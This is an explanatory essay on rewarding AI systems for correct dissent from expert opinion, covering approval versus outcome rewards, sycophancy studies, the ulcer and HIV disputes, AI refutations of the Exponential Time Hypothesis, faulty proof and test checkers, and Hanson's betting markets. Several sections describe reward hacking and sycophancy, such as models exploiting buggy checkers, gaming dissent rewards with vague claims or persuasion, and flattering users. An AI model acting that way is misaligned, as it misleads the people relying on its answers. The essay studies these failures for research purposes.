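# Rewarding AI for Correct Dissent from Expert Opinion

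## Why approval by today's experts penalises correct dissent

Expert consensus is what most specialists in a field believe at a given time. It is usually the best guide a non-specialist has, but it is sometimes wrong. Correct dissent is a claim that departs from the consensus and turns out to be right, as when two Australian doctors argued in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. Developers train many AI systems partly on people's judgements of the systems' answers. If the people judging share a mistake, training pushes the system to repeat the mistake rather than correct it.

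Researchers have proposed or tried several ways of crediting an AI that is right when the experts are wrong. They include machine-checked proof, betting on disputed claims, scoring an AI by how much it improves on the expert forecast, training on events whose outcomes are now known, training on past reversals of opinion, rewarding research ideas for later citations or results, debate, and payment for finding errors.

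### How a reward becomes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces several answers to a question. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the first model's reward.

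Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the model's starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for what ideal training does under that penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly training changes the model. Whether an answer is true affects the result only through the reward. The old probability also matters, because if the model never gives a dissenting answer during training, that probability is zero, and multiplying it by any reward still gives zero.

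An approval reward is a training signal that evaluators give by endorsing an answer now. An outcome reward comes once events, a test or a proof checker show whether the answer was right. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, uses "outcome reward" for rewards that depend only on whether the final answer is correct, such as those used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and those in coding systems that run the model's program.

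An automatically graded reward can still be an approval reward. Suppose a developer in 1983 had graded a model on exam questions about the stomach. Even if the grading had been automatic and exact, it would have rewarded agreement with the stomach specialists who wrote the answer key.

### Four cases and a worked example

An AI can agree with the consensus or dissent from it, and the consensus can be right or wrong.

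| Case | AI's answer | Experts | Approval reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agreement | Agrees | Right | High | High |
| Wrong agreement | Agrees | Wrong | High | Low |
| Wrong dissent | Dissents | Right | Low | Low |
| Correct dissent | Dissents | Wrong | Low | High |

Rewarding expert approval and rewarding correctness give the same result whenever the experts are right. This is a good argument for approval reward, since experts are right on most settled questions. But if the consensus is wrong on five questions in a hundred, approval reward favours the wrong answer on those five. Because the two rewards differ only there, a model's average accuracy will hardly show the problem.

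Suppose an AI puts a well-founded 80% probability on the experts being wrong about the cause of some disease. Evaluators from the field endorse the standard answer 90% of the time. They endorse the dissenting answer 10% of the time, because a good argument persuades a few of them. If endorsement earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the AI expects a reward of 0.9 for agreeing with the experts and 0.1 for dissenting. These expected rewards would be the same if the AI's probability were 99%. If the AI instead earned 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it would expect 0.2 for agreeing and 0.8 for dissenting.

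In the formula above, with β at 5, a reward gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of agreement by e^4, or about 55. A model that initially agreed half the time would end up agreeing about 98% of the time.

A developer could mix the two rewards, giving approval weight w and the outcome weight 1 − w. Agreement then earns 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) and dissent earns 0.1w + 0.8(1 − w), so dissent earns more only if w is below about 43%. Adding some outcome reward to a system that relies mainly on approval may therefore not change which answer earns more reward, even when the AI has strong grounds to disagree.

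Evaluators can often recognise a correct dissent, and the argument above does not apply when they do. A specialist who has made a calculation error, for example, will usually concede once someone points to the line, so approval reward works well in such cases. The problem arises with claims that experts cannot yet check, or whose evidence they are inclined to discount.

The closest measurements of the size of this bias concern sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what its user believes even when the user is mistaken. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false belief from the user, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm not sure." For each prompt they produced 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.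 The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the rest.

The reward models favoured correction more often than not, and the study tested agreement with a user, not with a profession. But one of its explanations applies to both. Raters may prefer answers that match their own beliefs, so a rater who shares the user's misconception will rate the correction lower. When the misconception is the consensus of a field and the raters come from that field, most of them share it. The preference for agreement should then be stronger than on trivia questions, though the experiment did not test this.

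*Epistemic Traps* (2026) similarly models sycophancy as the predictable result of feedback that favours agreement and a learner whose picture of human preferences is too simple to represent what people really want. Such a learner can settle on agreement as the way to earn reward. Sycophancy has also affected deployed systems. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o after the model became too flattering to be reliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026).

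Shapira and colleagues also contrast reward models with proof checkers and software tests in a way that matters for the remedies. A proof checker or test that rewards wrong answers has a fault that an engineer can look for. A reward model that favours agreement may have no fault, because it may accurately record what the raters preferred.

### Two dissents that looked alike

In 1982 doctors regarded stress and lifestyle as the main causes of peptic ulcers (Nobel Assembly, 2005). Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won the Nobel Prize for showing otherwise. Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed spiral bacteria in stomach biopsies in 1979. In 1982 he and Marshall, a trainee in internal medicine, studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in all 13 who had duodenal ulcers. The Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's submission to its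 1983 meeting. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but antibiotics cured him before an ulcer could form.

The sceptics had a point at this stage. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) calls the evidence of the mid-1980s meagre, and reports that even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting disliked hearing it pushed so hard without careful experiments. Marshall and his colleagues ran such an experiment between 1985 and 1987. After ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of the patients who no longer had detectable bacteria, compared with 61% of those whose infection persisted. Other groups got similar results. In February 1994, a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that infected ulcer patients need antimicrobial drugs as well as drugs that reduce acid (Yamada, Searle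 and colleagues, 1994, *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*).

Peter Duesberg's dissent, unlike Marshall's, proved wrong. In 1987 Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in an article that HIV is not sufficient to cause AIDS and that no good evidence showed it to be necessary. He had better credentials than Marshall. In 1970 he and Peter Vogt had discovered viral oncogenes, genes through which certain viruses cause cancer, and he belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. His complaint also had some basis. Hehlmann (2026), a friend of Duesberg's, recalls in the obituary *Prof. Peter Duesberg* that how infection led to AIDS was still far from clear when Duesberg raised his objections.

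The evidence against Duesberg's view then grew. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* (Karetnikov, 2015) explains that AIDS occurs only in people with HIV, and that high levels of the virus predict who will develop the disease. Accidental infections of laboratory workers and dental patients provided evidence that researchers could not ethically have produced on purpose. Duesberg kept his view, and it reached the South African president Thabo Mbeki, who in 2000 invited him to debate it with HIV scientists. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* (Smith, 2024) counts Duesberg among the influences on Mbeki and cites an estimate that 330,000 people died, and 35,000 babies were born with HIV, between 2000 and 2005 because the government did not use existing treatments. *The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* explains that the estimate compares the number of people who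 received the drugs with the number the country could reasonably have treated. The estimate therefore depends partly on a judgement of what was feasible.

An outsider in 1987 would have had trouble telling these two cases apart. Both were disputes over whether a microbe causes a disease, and both had a stubborn dissenter, a sceptical profession and gaps in the account of how the disease develops. Anyone going by reputation would have backed Duesberg, the academician, over Marshall, the trainee. The important difference was that Marshall's claim implied that clearing the infection should heal the ulcer, and he ran a trial to check this, while Duesberg never did experimental work on AIDS.

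A reward for dissent therefore needs a penalty for wrong dissent. Suppose the reward is 0 for agreement, 1 for correct dissent and −C for wrong dissent. An AI that thinks the experts are wrong with probability p expects a reward of p − (1 − p)C from dissenting, which is positive only when p is above C/(1 + C). If C is zero, the expected reward is positive even when p is 1%, and the AI learns to contradict everybody. If C is 3, the threshold is 75%, so the AI with 80% confidence in the example above still gains by dissenting. Proper scoring rules, which score a stated probability so that honest reporting gives the highest expected score, achieve much the same without forcing a choice between yes and no.

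The starting value of p should depend on the base rate, which here means how often expert consensus is overturned across all cases. Imagine 1,000 expert claims, of which 20 are wrong. An AI correctly objects to 16 of the 20, but also mistakenly objects to 5% of the sound claims, which makes 49. Only 16 of its 65 objections are right, or about a quarter, even though it caught most of the errors. An AI that ignored the base rate would greatly overestimate how likely its objections were to be right. Famous cases don't help in estimating the base rate, because people retell Marshall's story and forget most of the dissenters who were wrong.

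### What counts as vindication

Vindication is the event that shows a dissenting claim was right. There are three kinds, and the ulcer dispute included something close to each.

A resolved outcome settles a question by a rule fixed in advance, such as whether treated patients' ulcers heal by the tenth week. This leaves little room for personal preference, but it settles only the question asked.

Proof and replication check or repeat the reasoning itself. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, and a replication is a second experiment that finds the same result. Replication can confirm a finding without confirming the dissenter's interpretation of it. In 1985, for example, Marshall and his colleagues found the same link between bacteria and disease at a second hospital, but it was still only a correlation.

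The remaining kind is a change in expert opinion, such as the NIH panel's statement of 1994. That panel was especially careful. Its members had no record of advocacy on the question, and they met after the treatment trials were in. But expert opinion also changes for worse reasons. Researchers had reported bacteria in the human stomach several times before 1954, when a study that did not use the silver stain later favoured by Warren found none and attributed the earlier sightings to contamination. Specialists largely accepted this. If an AI in the 1950s had been rewarded for anticipating changes in expert opinion, it would have gained by dismissing the bacteria. This amounts to rewarding expert approval after a delay. The reward also gives a persuasive AI a reason to bring about the change of opinion that it is rewarded for predicting.

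Even one sound vindication is weak evidence of good judgment. An AI that denies 20 consensus claims at random, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrong, has a 64% chance of being right at least once. A developer who kept whichever model had such a success would often be keeping a lucky one. Even someone with a real achievement can be wrong about the next claim, as Duesberg was about HIV after being right about oncogenes. A fair score therefore has to cover a long run of claims, including the failures.

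### Questions for any design

An evaluation of a design should start with who or what decides that the dissenter was right. Proof checkers, market settlement rules, later experiments and panels of judges fail in different ways. If today's experts make the final decision, the design still penalises correct answers that they disagree with.

Correct dissent can also take years or decades to be accepted. Twelve years passed between the 1982 ulcer study and the NIH panel. Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912, died decades before most geologists accepted it. Designers cannot pause a training run for that long, so they must either pick claims that will be settled quickly or use old disputes whose answers are already known. With old disputes, information about the outcome can reach a model that is supposed to be predicting it, a problem called leakage.

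Coverage also matters, and fast, certain tests tend to cover fewer kinds of claims. A program can check a proof in minutes but cannot check in the same way whether a bacterium causes ulcers. Many of the claims on which people would most want a second opinion, about the causes of a disease or the effects of a policy, have no quick test.

Finally, an AI could game the reward, collecting it without being usefully right. It might dissent only where the consensus is already weakening, word its claims so loosely that almost any result fits them, exploit a flaw in the checker, or persuade a judge who cannot tell that it is wrong.

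## Machine-checked proofs that contradicted expert belief

A mathematical proof that a computer can check is the fastest way to settle a dispute with experts. In October 2026, AI systems found a faster method for a famous logic problem and another for multiplying whole numbers. Most specialists had thought both were impossible. The logic result came with a machine-checked proof, but the multiplication result at first did not, so experts had to judge it by other means.

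### What a proof checker verifies

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a program to check them. Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, confirms that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps under a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The test is the same whether specialists expected the theorem to be true or doubted it.

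A developer can turn proof checking into an outcome reward by giving 1 for a proof that the proof assistant's kernel accepts and 0 otherwise. Expert belief can still bias the reward through the choice of problems. If specialists are 95% sure of a conjecture, the developer may ask the model only for a proof of it. The model would then receive no reward if the conjecture is false, even for a correct refutation. Giving the same reward for a proof of the conjecture or of its negation removes this bias. To give a larger reward for the surprising answer, the developer would also need to record the specialists' 95% estimate in advance.

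### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The logic problem is called 3-SAT. A formula has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition names three variables or their negations, at least one of which must hold. The question is whether some assignment of true and false meets every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2^n steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but their running time still grew exponentially.

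In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is some constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. The strong version, SETH, states that as the conditions in the formulas get longer, the best possible running time approaches 2^n. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH would also refute SETH.

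In January 2026, the survey *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"* called SETH "by now a well-accepted hypothesis". The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow had been more guarded in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions*, a 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity. He wrote that nobody could be completely confident of SETH or of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, but he thought researchers were unlikely to disprove such assumptions soon. In October 2026, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and refuted SETH.

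The grounds for such beliefs were weak by the standards of mathematics. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published an old draft giving his reasons for believing two similar conjectures about the speed of algorithms. Many people had tried and failed to find faster methods, and he thought none existed. He noted that the first reason was not mathematical evidence. Convenience also played a part. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT, told the interviewer Peterman in *MIT Complexity Theorist* that SETH "makes a convenient worldview", because it implies that many textbook algorithms are already the best possible.

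In his slides *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, from his years at Stanford, Williams himself wrote that he believed SETH to be false and that this was the minority opinion. In 2018 he published a list of estimated likelihoods that gave a 20% chance to P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow, in a Computational Complexity post that year, considered this nearly 20 points too high. If P = NP, then 3-SAT has a fast algorithm and ETH is false, so anyone who gives P = NP a 20% chance must give ETH at least a 20% chance of being false.

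Williams's case also shows a weakness of rewarding proofs. He had tried to refute SETH since before it had a name, and he told Peterman in August 2026 that he still had not succeeded. A system that rewards accepted proofs would have given him nothing for his correct belief that SETH was false. He said his failed attempts led him to solve other problems, though, and it would have rewarded those solutions.

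The refutation came two months later. On October 26 OpenAI announced an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is at most a polynomial factor times

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. As n grows, log log n divided by √(log n) shrinks towards zero. The exponent therefore eventually falls below cn for any c above zero, however small, and that contradicts ETH. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough. Anthropic then released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also with a Lean proof. Two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, posted simpler arguments within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another a month later.

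Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that it was safe to assume ETH, a 27-year-old hypothesis in his own field, was "toast", although he had not verified the proof himself. Sceptics of the ulcer bacterium took about a decade to change their minds.

A correct dissent may still have little practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's settings that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. Fortnow adds that the result gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the travelling salesman. The result removes the support for the many claims derived from ETH but does not show that they are false.

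### Multiplication in fewer than n log n steps

Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. People believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until a 23-year-old student found a faster one in 1960, according to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). A 1971 method needed about n × log n × log log n steps, and in 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published one that needs about n × log n. Experts widely believed that no method could be faster than that, according to *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026).

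A bound can be appealing partly because it looks like a final answer. Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) discusses an example from route planning. From 1976, the best fast algorithm for one version of the travelling salesman problem guaranteed a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some researchers thought that 1.5, a "pretty number", was the limit. In 2020, three researchers lowered the factor by 1/10^36, which was too little to be useful in practice but showed that 1.5 was not the limit.

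OpenAI's multiplication result is similar. On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. One of them gives a multiplication algorithm that takes about n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε in the first version is 2^−182. The saving is effectively zero for any number a person could write down. Harvey still calls the improvement enormous, because any fixed power of log n, however small, eventually outgrows the log log n factors that decades of earlier work had removed. He remarks that this result, unlike most of the other startling ones in the release, was not supposed to be true.

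Harvey is one of the few people who fully understand the 2021 algorithm, so his reaction shows how an expert handles such a claim without a machine-checked proof. On October 20, he knew of no such proof. He had tried to read the paper, given up, and then questioned the AI model Claude Fable 5.1 about it for two weeks. He concluded that the result was plausible but stressed that he had not checked the details. He wrote that a Lean proof would greatly raise his confidence, provided that a Lean expert had checked the definitions and the statement of the main theorem.

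An approval reward might have worked here, since the right expert was willing to spend two weeks on a claim he found ridiculous. Few claims get that much attention, and this one had a leading company's reputation behind it. A related result got firmer support in November, when OpenAI released a paper showing that the Fourier transform, a standard tool of signal processing, can also be computed in fewer than n log n operations. The paper came with a Lean proof, and Maier (2026) reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked the proof.

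### What is known about the training

According to Anthropic's note on the origin of its ETH paper, an internal research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The note does not describe the rewards that trained the model, and OpenAI had not released the model behind its own results. Proof checking may have shaped either model during training or only confirmed what the model had found. The October results therefore show that a dissent can earn credit without expert approval, but they are not evidence that any particular reward produced it.

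The models did not mainly contradict experts. Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that one result they proved, that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, was "never in serious doubt". He does list another reversal, in which a question about quantum computing that he helped pose in 2007 had a positive answer, though most specialists had expected a negative one. Most attempts did not settle the question either way. OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026).

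### Proofs without checks, and checks of the wrong statement

Aaronson notes that only some of the October results came with a Lean proof. For the rest, readers had to rely on the written argument. Grossman (2026) reports in *Mathslopapocalypse*, citing the news site Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day and revised 14 more. Lean's kernel catches any error that breaks a step, but only after somebody has translated the argument into Lean.

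The translation can be laborious in the field where these reversals happened. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of a well-known short proof. Claude could formalise the clever part without much trouble. The hard part was showing that a computer can carry out a few simple operations on strings of bits in a reasonable time, a fact so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in his own write-up. Claims about running time depend on many such facts.

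Even a complete Lean proof doesn't establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), considers this a bigger worry than bugs in Lean. For example, any theorem that begins "for every even prime number greater than 2" is true because there are no such numbers, and the kernel will accept a proof of it. In the ETH case, a definition of running time that failed to count some of the work could make a slow algorithm look fast. Szeider therefore read OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, for the weaker bound. Reading the statement takes far less work than checking the whole proof, but it requires someone who understands both Lean and the subject.

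A training run may involve many thousands of statements, too many for people to read. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic rewards, describes an audit of five sets of formal problems that reported 4,833 faults, including vacuous and unprovable statements. The survey also cites a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements before proving them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were right, well short of the certainty that people associate with proof.

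### What models learn from a faulty checker

Developers use the same kind of reward well beyond mathematics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares a model's answer with a key or runs the model's code against tests. Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when that program accepts wrong answers.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of a small coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python exercises. One version earned reward by passing the original tests, about three per exercise, which let some wrong programs through, while the other had to pass a separate set of roughly a hundred tests per exercise. The training was otherwise the same, and Zhang repeated each run with five random seeds. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new exercises the model trained on the stronger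 tests scored only 0.20 points higher. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that had earned reward under the weak tests but failed the stronger ones, and judged about 48% to be truly wrong. The rest failed because the tests were faulty. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 training steps, and the model already wrote the same wrong programs before training. Two other small models gave broadly similar results.

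Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, searched for faults in checkers directly, without training a language model. He wrote checkers with deliberate bugs, such as one that accepted an arithmetic answer if the first number anywhere in the text was correct, and paired each with a stricter version. The buggy arithmetic checker accepted 83% of the wrong answers he generated, and the strict one accepted none. A simple search that kept and altered high-scoring answers reached an average reward of 0.97 with the buggy checker, though only 15% of its answers were correct. In 94 of 100 trials, two queries were enough to find an answer that wrongly earned reward.

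Zhang's results look reassuring and Ray's alarming, but the experiments tested different things. Ray planted the bugs, and his search drew on a pool of answers that included some that exploited them. His results show how quickly a search can find such answers when they are available, not how often real checkers have weaknesses. Zhang studied naturally occurring faults in a widely used test set. Each fault let through particular wrong programs on particular exercises, so there was no general trick to learn. His models were also small and his runs short, so the result may not hold for a model capable enough to look for weaknesses.

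Gupta and Joshi find across the literature that whether the model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study they cite, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% without reversals. In another, a checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 86% to under 1%.

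A misstated theorem resembles Zhang's faulty tests, because it rewards a wrong answer to one problem every time. A bug in the Lean kernel would be closer to Ray's, since a model that found it might be able to prove any statement. Gasarch expects people to find and fix some bugs in Lean.

Such errors do the most harm when the reward is for dissent, because experts are rarely wrong, which magnifies the effect of a checker's mistakes as well as a dissenter's. If experts are wrong about 1% of the conjectures they believe, and a model soundly refutes half of those, but the checker also accepts bogus refutations of 1% of the true conjectures, only about a third of the accepted refutations are correct. If the checker's error rate is 0.1%, the share rises to about five in six. The reward should not depend on whether experts doubt a refutation, but their doubt is a good reason to check it again with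 a different checker and a fresh reading of the statement.

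## Hanson's proposal to bet on disputed scientific claims

Proof checkers can't settle most scientific disputes. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, suggested in *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) that scientists bet on them in markets he called "idea futures". A dissenter would bet money at odds reflecting what other people believe, and would collect if later evidence supported the claim. The journal *Social Epistemology* published a version, *Could gambling save science?* (1995).

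### Being popular and being right

Hanson complained that universities reward academics for being popular rather than for being right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. A dissenter who is later proved right may get some credit, but that is little help to someone who has already failed to get tenure. He made an exception for the most experimental fields, where results come quickly and often enough for even a disliked researcher to earn a reputation.

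Hanson's remedy starts from the principle that someone who is right with a minority should gain more credit than someone who is right with the majority. To stop people from backing every odd claim, those who are wrong should lose credit, and the ratio of possible loss to possible gain should depend on how unusual the position is. A bet at the going odds has all these features.

The idea of settling scientific disputes by betting is old. Hanson quotes a challenge that chemical physicians made in about 1651 to the established physicians, who kept them from teaching in the British schools. Each side would stake 300 florins. They would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, treat half each, and count the funerals.

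### Coupons, prices and judges

In Hanson's scheme, a bank takes $10 and issues two coupons. One pays $10 if it rains next Monday, and the other pays $10 if it does not. Exactly one will pay, so the bank takes no risk. The buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, its price implies a 32% chance of rain. The same method works for any claim that someone agrees to judge. The stake can be shares instead of cash, so it earns a return while the dispute lasts.

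Suppose most specialists doubt a theory, and a coupon that pays $1 if the theory turns out to be right trades at 20 cents. One trader buys 100 coupons and another sells 100.

| | Backs the theory | Backs the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | $20 | $80 |
| Gains if right | $80 | $20 |
| Loses if wrong | $20 | $80 |
| Breaks even if the theory's chance is | 20% | 20% |

A trader who gives the theory a 50% chance expects the 100 coupons, bought for $20, to be worth $50, for a profit of $30. A trader who gives it 10% expects to lose $10. A dissenter who gives it 35% agrees with the experts that it is probably false, but should still buy, because a coupon that costs 20 cents is worth 35 cents at those odds.

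The odds also set the penalty for wrong dissent, called C in the earlier reward scheme, which a developer would otherwise have to guess. Here C is 20/80, or 0.25. If the experts were surer and the coupons cost 1 cent, a successful dissenter would gain 99 times the stake. But a trader who bought every such coupon would still only break even if the experts' 1% were accurate, because 99 out of 100 bets would lose.

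Hanson would let the author of a claim choose its wording, find an organisation to judge which coupon pays, and set a date for the judging. The judges could give a divided verdict, such as 98% for the theory, and the coupons would pay in that proportion. The judges' fee would come out of the coupons' value, which gives traders a reason to sell before the judging starts. To keep the judges honest, a separate group could judge the same question later or with a bigger budget, and traders could bet on that verdict too. The first judges would have to put part of their fee into coupons that pay only if the second group agrees with them.

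Careful judging can cost more than a small market can pay in fees, so Hanson proposes a lottery. In his example, the market holds $10, the fee may not exceed 10%, and the judge wants $5. The market gambles the whole $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it loses, every coupon becomes worthless and nobody needs to judge the claim. If it wins, every coupon is worth five times as much, and 10% of the $50 pays the judge. The coupons' average value stays the same, but the judge works only one time in five. Traders who dislike the extra risk can insure themselves by betting on the other side of the lottery.

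### Continental drift

Hanson's main historical example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who argued in a 1915 book that the continents had once been joined and then drifted apart. He cited the fit of the coastlines and the matching rocks and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea.

Some of their objections were sound. Wegener supposed that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides pushed the continents through the ocean floor, and the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys showed that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also trusted surveys indicating that Greenland was moving west by metres or even tens of metres a year, but the North Atlantic widens by only about two centimetres a year. In the 1960s, studies of the sea floor showed that new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards, carrying the continents with it. Geologists then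 accepted that the continents had moved, but they did not accept Wegener's explanation of how.

Hanson overstates Wegener's isolation when he writes that Wegener died an intellectual outcast in 1930. Wegener had held a professorship at Graz since 1924, and he died while leading an expedition in Greenland. A few well-known geologists, including Arthur Holmes and Alexander du Toit, supported him.

In Hanson's imagined market, Wegener opens the betting on continental drift by offering a token sum at 1-4 odds, which implies a 20% chance that the theory is true. An official body of geologists will judge it in a century. Opponents who call the theory impossible must either leave the price at 20% or bet enough to lower it, because ridicule alone would not move it. Colleagues who found the theory plausible but thought it unwise to say so could quietly bet on it.

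The wording of the claim would have mattered a lot, because Wegener was right that the continents had moved but wrong about the cause. A coupon on "the continents were once joined and have since moved apart" would have paid in full. One on "the Earth's rotation drives the continents through the ocean floor" would have paid nothing, and one on "Wegener's theory is correct" would have left the judges to argue over what percentage to pay. A dissenter with a sound main idea but a poor explanation for it should bet on the main idea alone.

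### Collecting before the verdict

A century is too long to wait for a reward, so Hanson relies on bettors being able to sell their coupons early. If Wegener had spent $20 on coupons at 20 cents and the evidence had later raised the price to 60 cents, he could have sold them for $60 without waiting for a verdict. Hanson imagines a laboratory that funds itself with such profits. It spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a very light particle, and finds that a high mass is much less likely than the market price implies. It bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and sells once other traders agree, for a profit of $400,000.

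Resale depends on other traders changing their minds. If they never do, the price stays at 20 cents and the dissenter has to hold the coupons until the verdict. Suppose the stake is invested in the stock market and the verdict is 50 years away. A trader who gives the theory a 50% chance expects to end up with 2.5 times as much as an ordinary investor, which is an extra return of less than 2% a year. Even a trader certain of being right would gain only about 3.3% a year extra. Hanson concedes that such returns may not attract anyone, and that a determined opponent could hold the price down until the dissenters gave up.

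Hanson replies that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds, knowing that they can sell them at any time. But buyers of a bond agree on what it will pay. In 1930, someone holding a coupon on continental drift could have sold it only for what a mostly sceptical profession would pay. Wegener lived 15 years after his book appeared, and the decisive evidence came more than 30 years after his death. Hanson allows that Wegener's children might have sold the coupons instead of him.

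Resale also changes what earns a trader money. Someone who plans to sell next year profits if other traders have become more confident in the claim by then, whether or not it is true. The final verdict keeps the price tied to the facts only if some traders are willing to wait for it.

### The weather forecaster

Hanson's living example of a wronged dissenter was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of long-term weather cycles. Corbyn had been betting on the weather with the bookmaker William Hill since June 1988. Hanson reported that Corbyn had won 80% of about 25 bets a month over the previous six months, with an average return of more than 90% per bet. The British weather service still refused to take Corbyn seriously, and Hanson asked whether he had not earned a hearing.

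Corbyn does seem to have won. Sharpe, the William Hill publicist who took Corbyn's bets, calls him "surprisingly successful" in his memoir, *Britain's oddest bets*. A sympathetic 2009 article in The Register, *Renegade weatherman drops his kimono*, reports that bookmakers banned Corbyn from betting on his own forecasts.

Hanson thought that the odds came from the Met Office, the national weather service, and treated Corbyn's bets as a contest with its forecasters. Andy Yeatman of the Met Office denied this in a 1997 letter to *Times Higher Education*, writing that it did advise William Hill, but only from historical weather data and never from its own forecasts. If so, Corbyn was betting against past averages, which a forecaster with ordinary methods might also beat. William Hill took the bets for the publicity, but according to Hanson it grew tired of losing and adjusted its odds.

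How much the winning streak proves depends heavily on whether the bets were independent. Hanson put the odds against luck at anywhere from 200 to 1 to 10^20 to 1. A rough reconstruction shows why the range is so wide. If Corbyn staked the same amount each time, his figures imply that a winning bet returned about 2.4 times the stake, which corresponds to a 42% chance of winning. At those odds, the chance of winning 120 of 150 independent bets is about 1 in 10^20. But a single cold spell can decide many bets at once. At the extreme, if all the bets in a month won or lost together, there would be only six results, and luck alone would give five or more wins about one time in 20.

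Later checks were mixed. Dennis Wheeler of the University of Sunderland studied Corbyn's gale warnings for Britain from October 1995 to September 1997. According to a reader's comment under *February Corbynwatch* (2008), a blog post by the climate scientist James Annan, Corbyn correctly forecast 23 gales, missed 18 (44% of those that occurred), and issued 21 false alarms (about half of his warnings). Wheeler still judged the forecasts better than chance, though by the smallest margin in winter, when gales are most common.

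Corbyn did worse when Annan himself checked four of the forecasts, for temperature and rainfall in January and February 2008. Corbyn had given them probabilities of 75 to 85%, but only one was correct. If each forecast had an independent 80% chance of being correct, one or none would be correct less than 3% of the time. Four forecasts are a small sample, but the result is enough to cast doubt on Corbyn's stated confidence.

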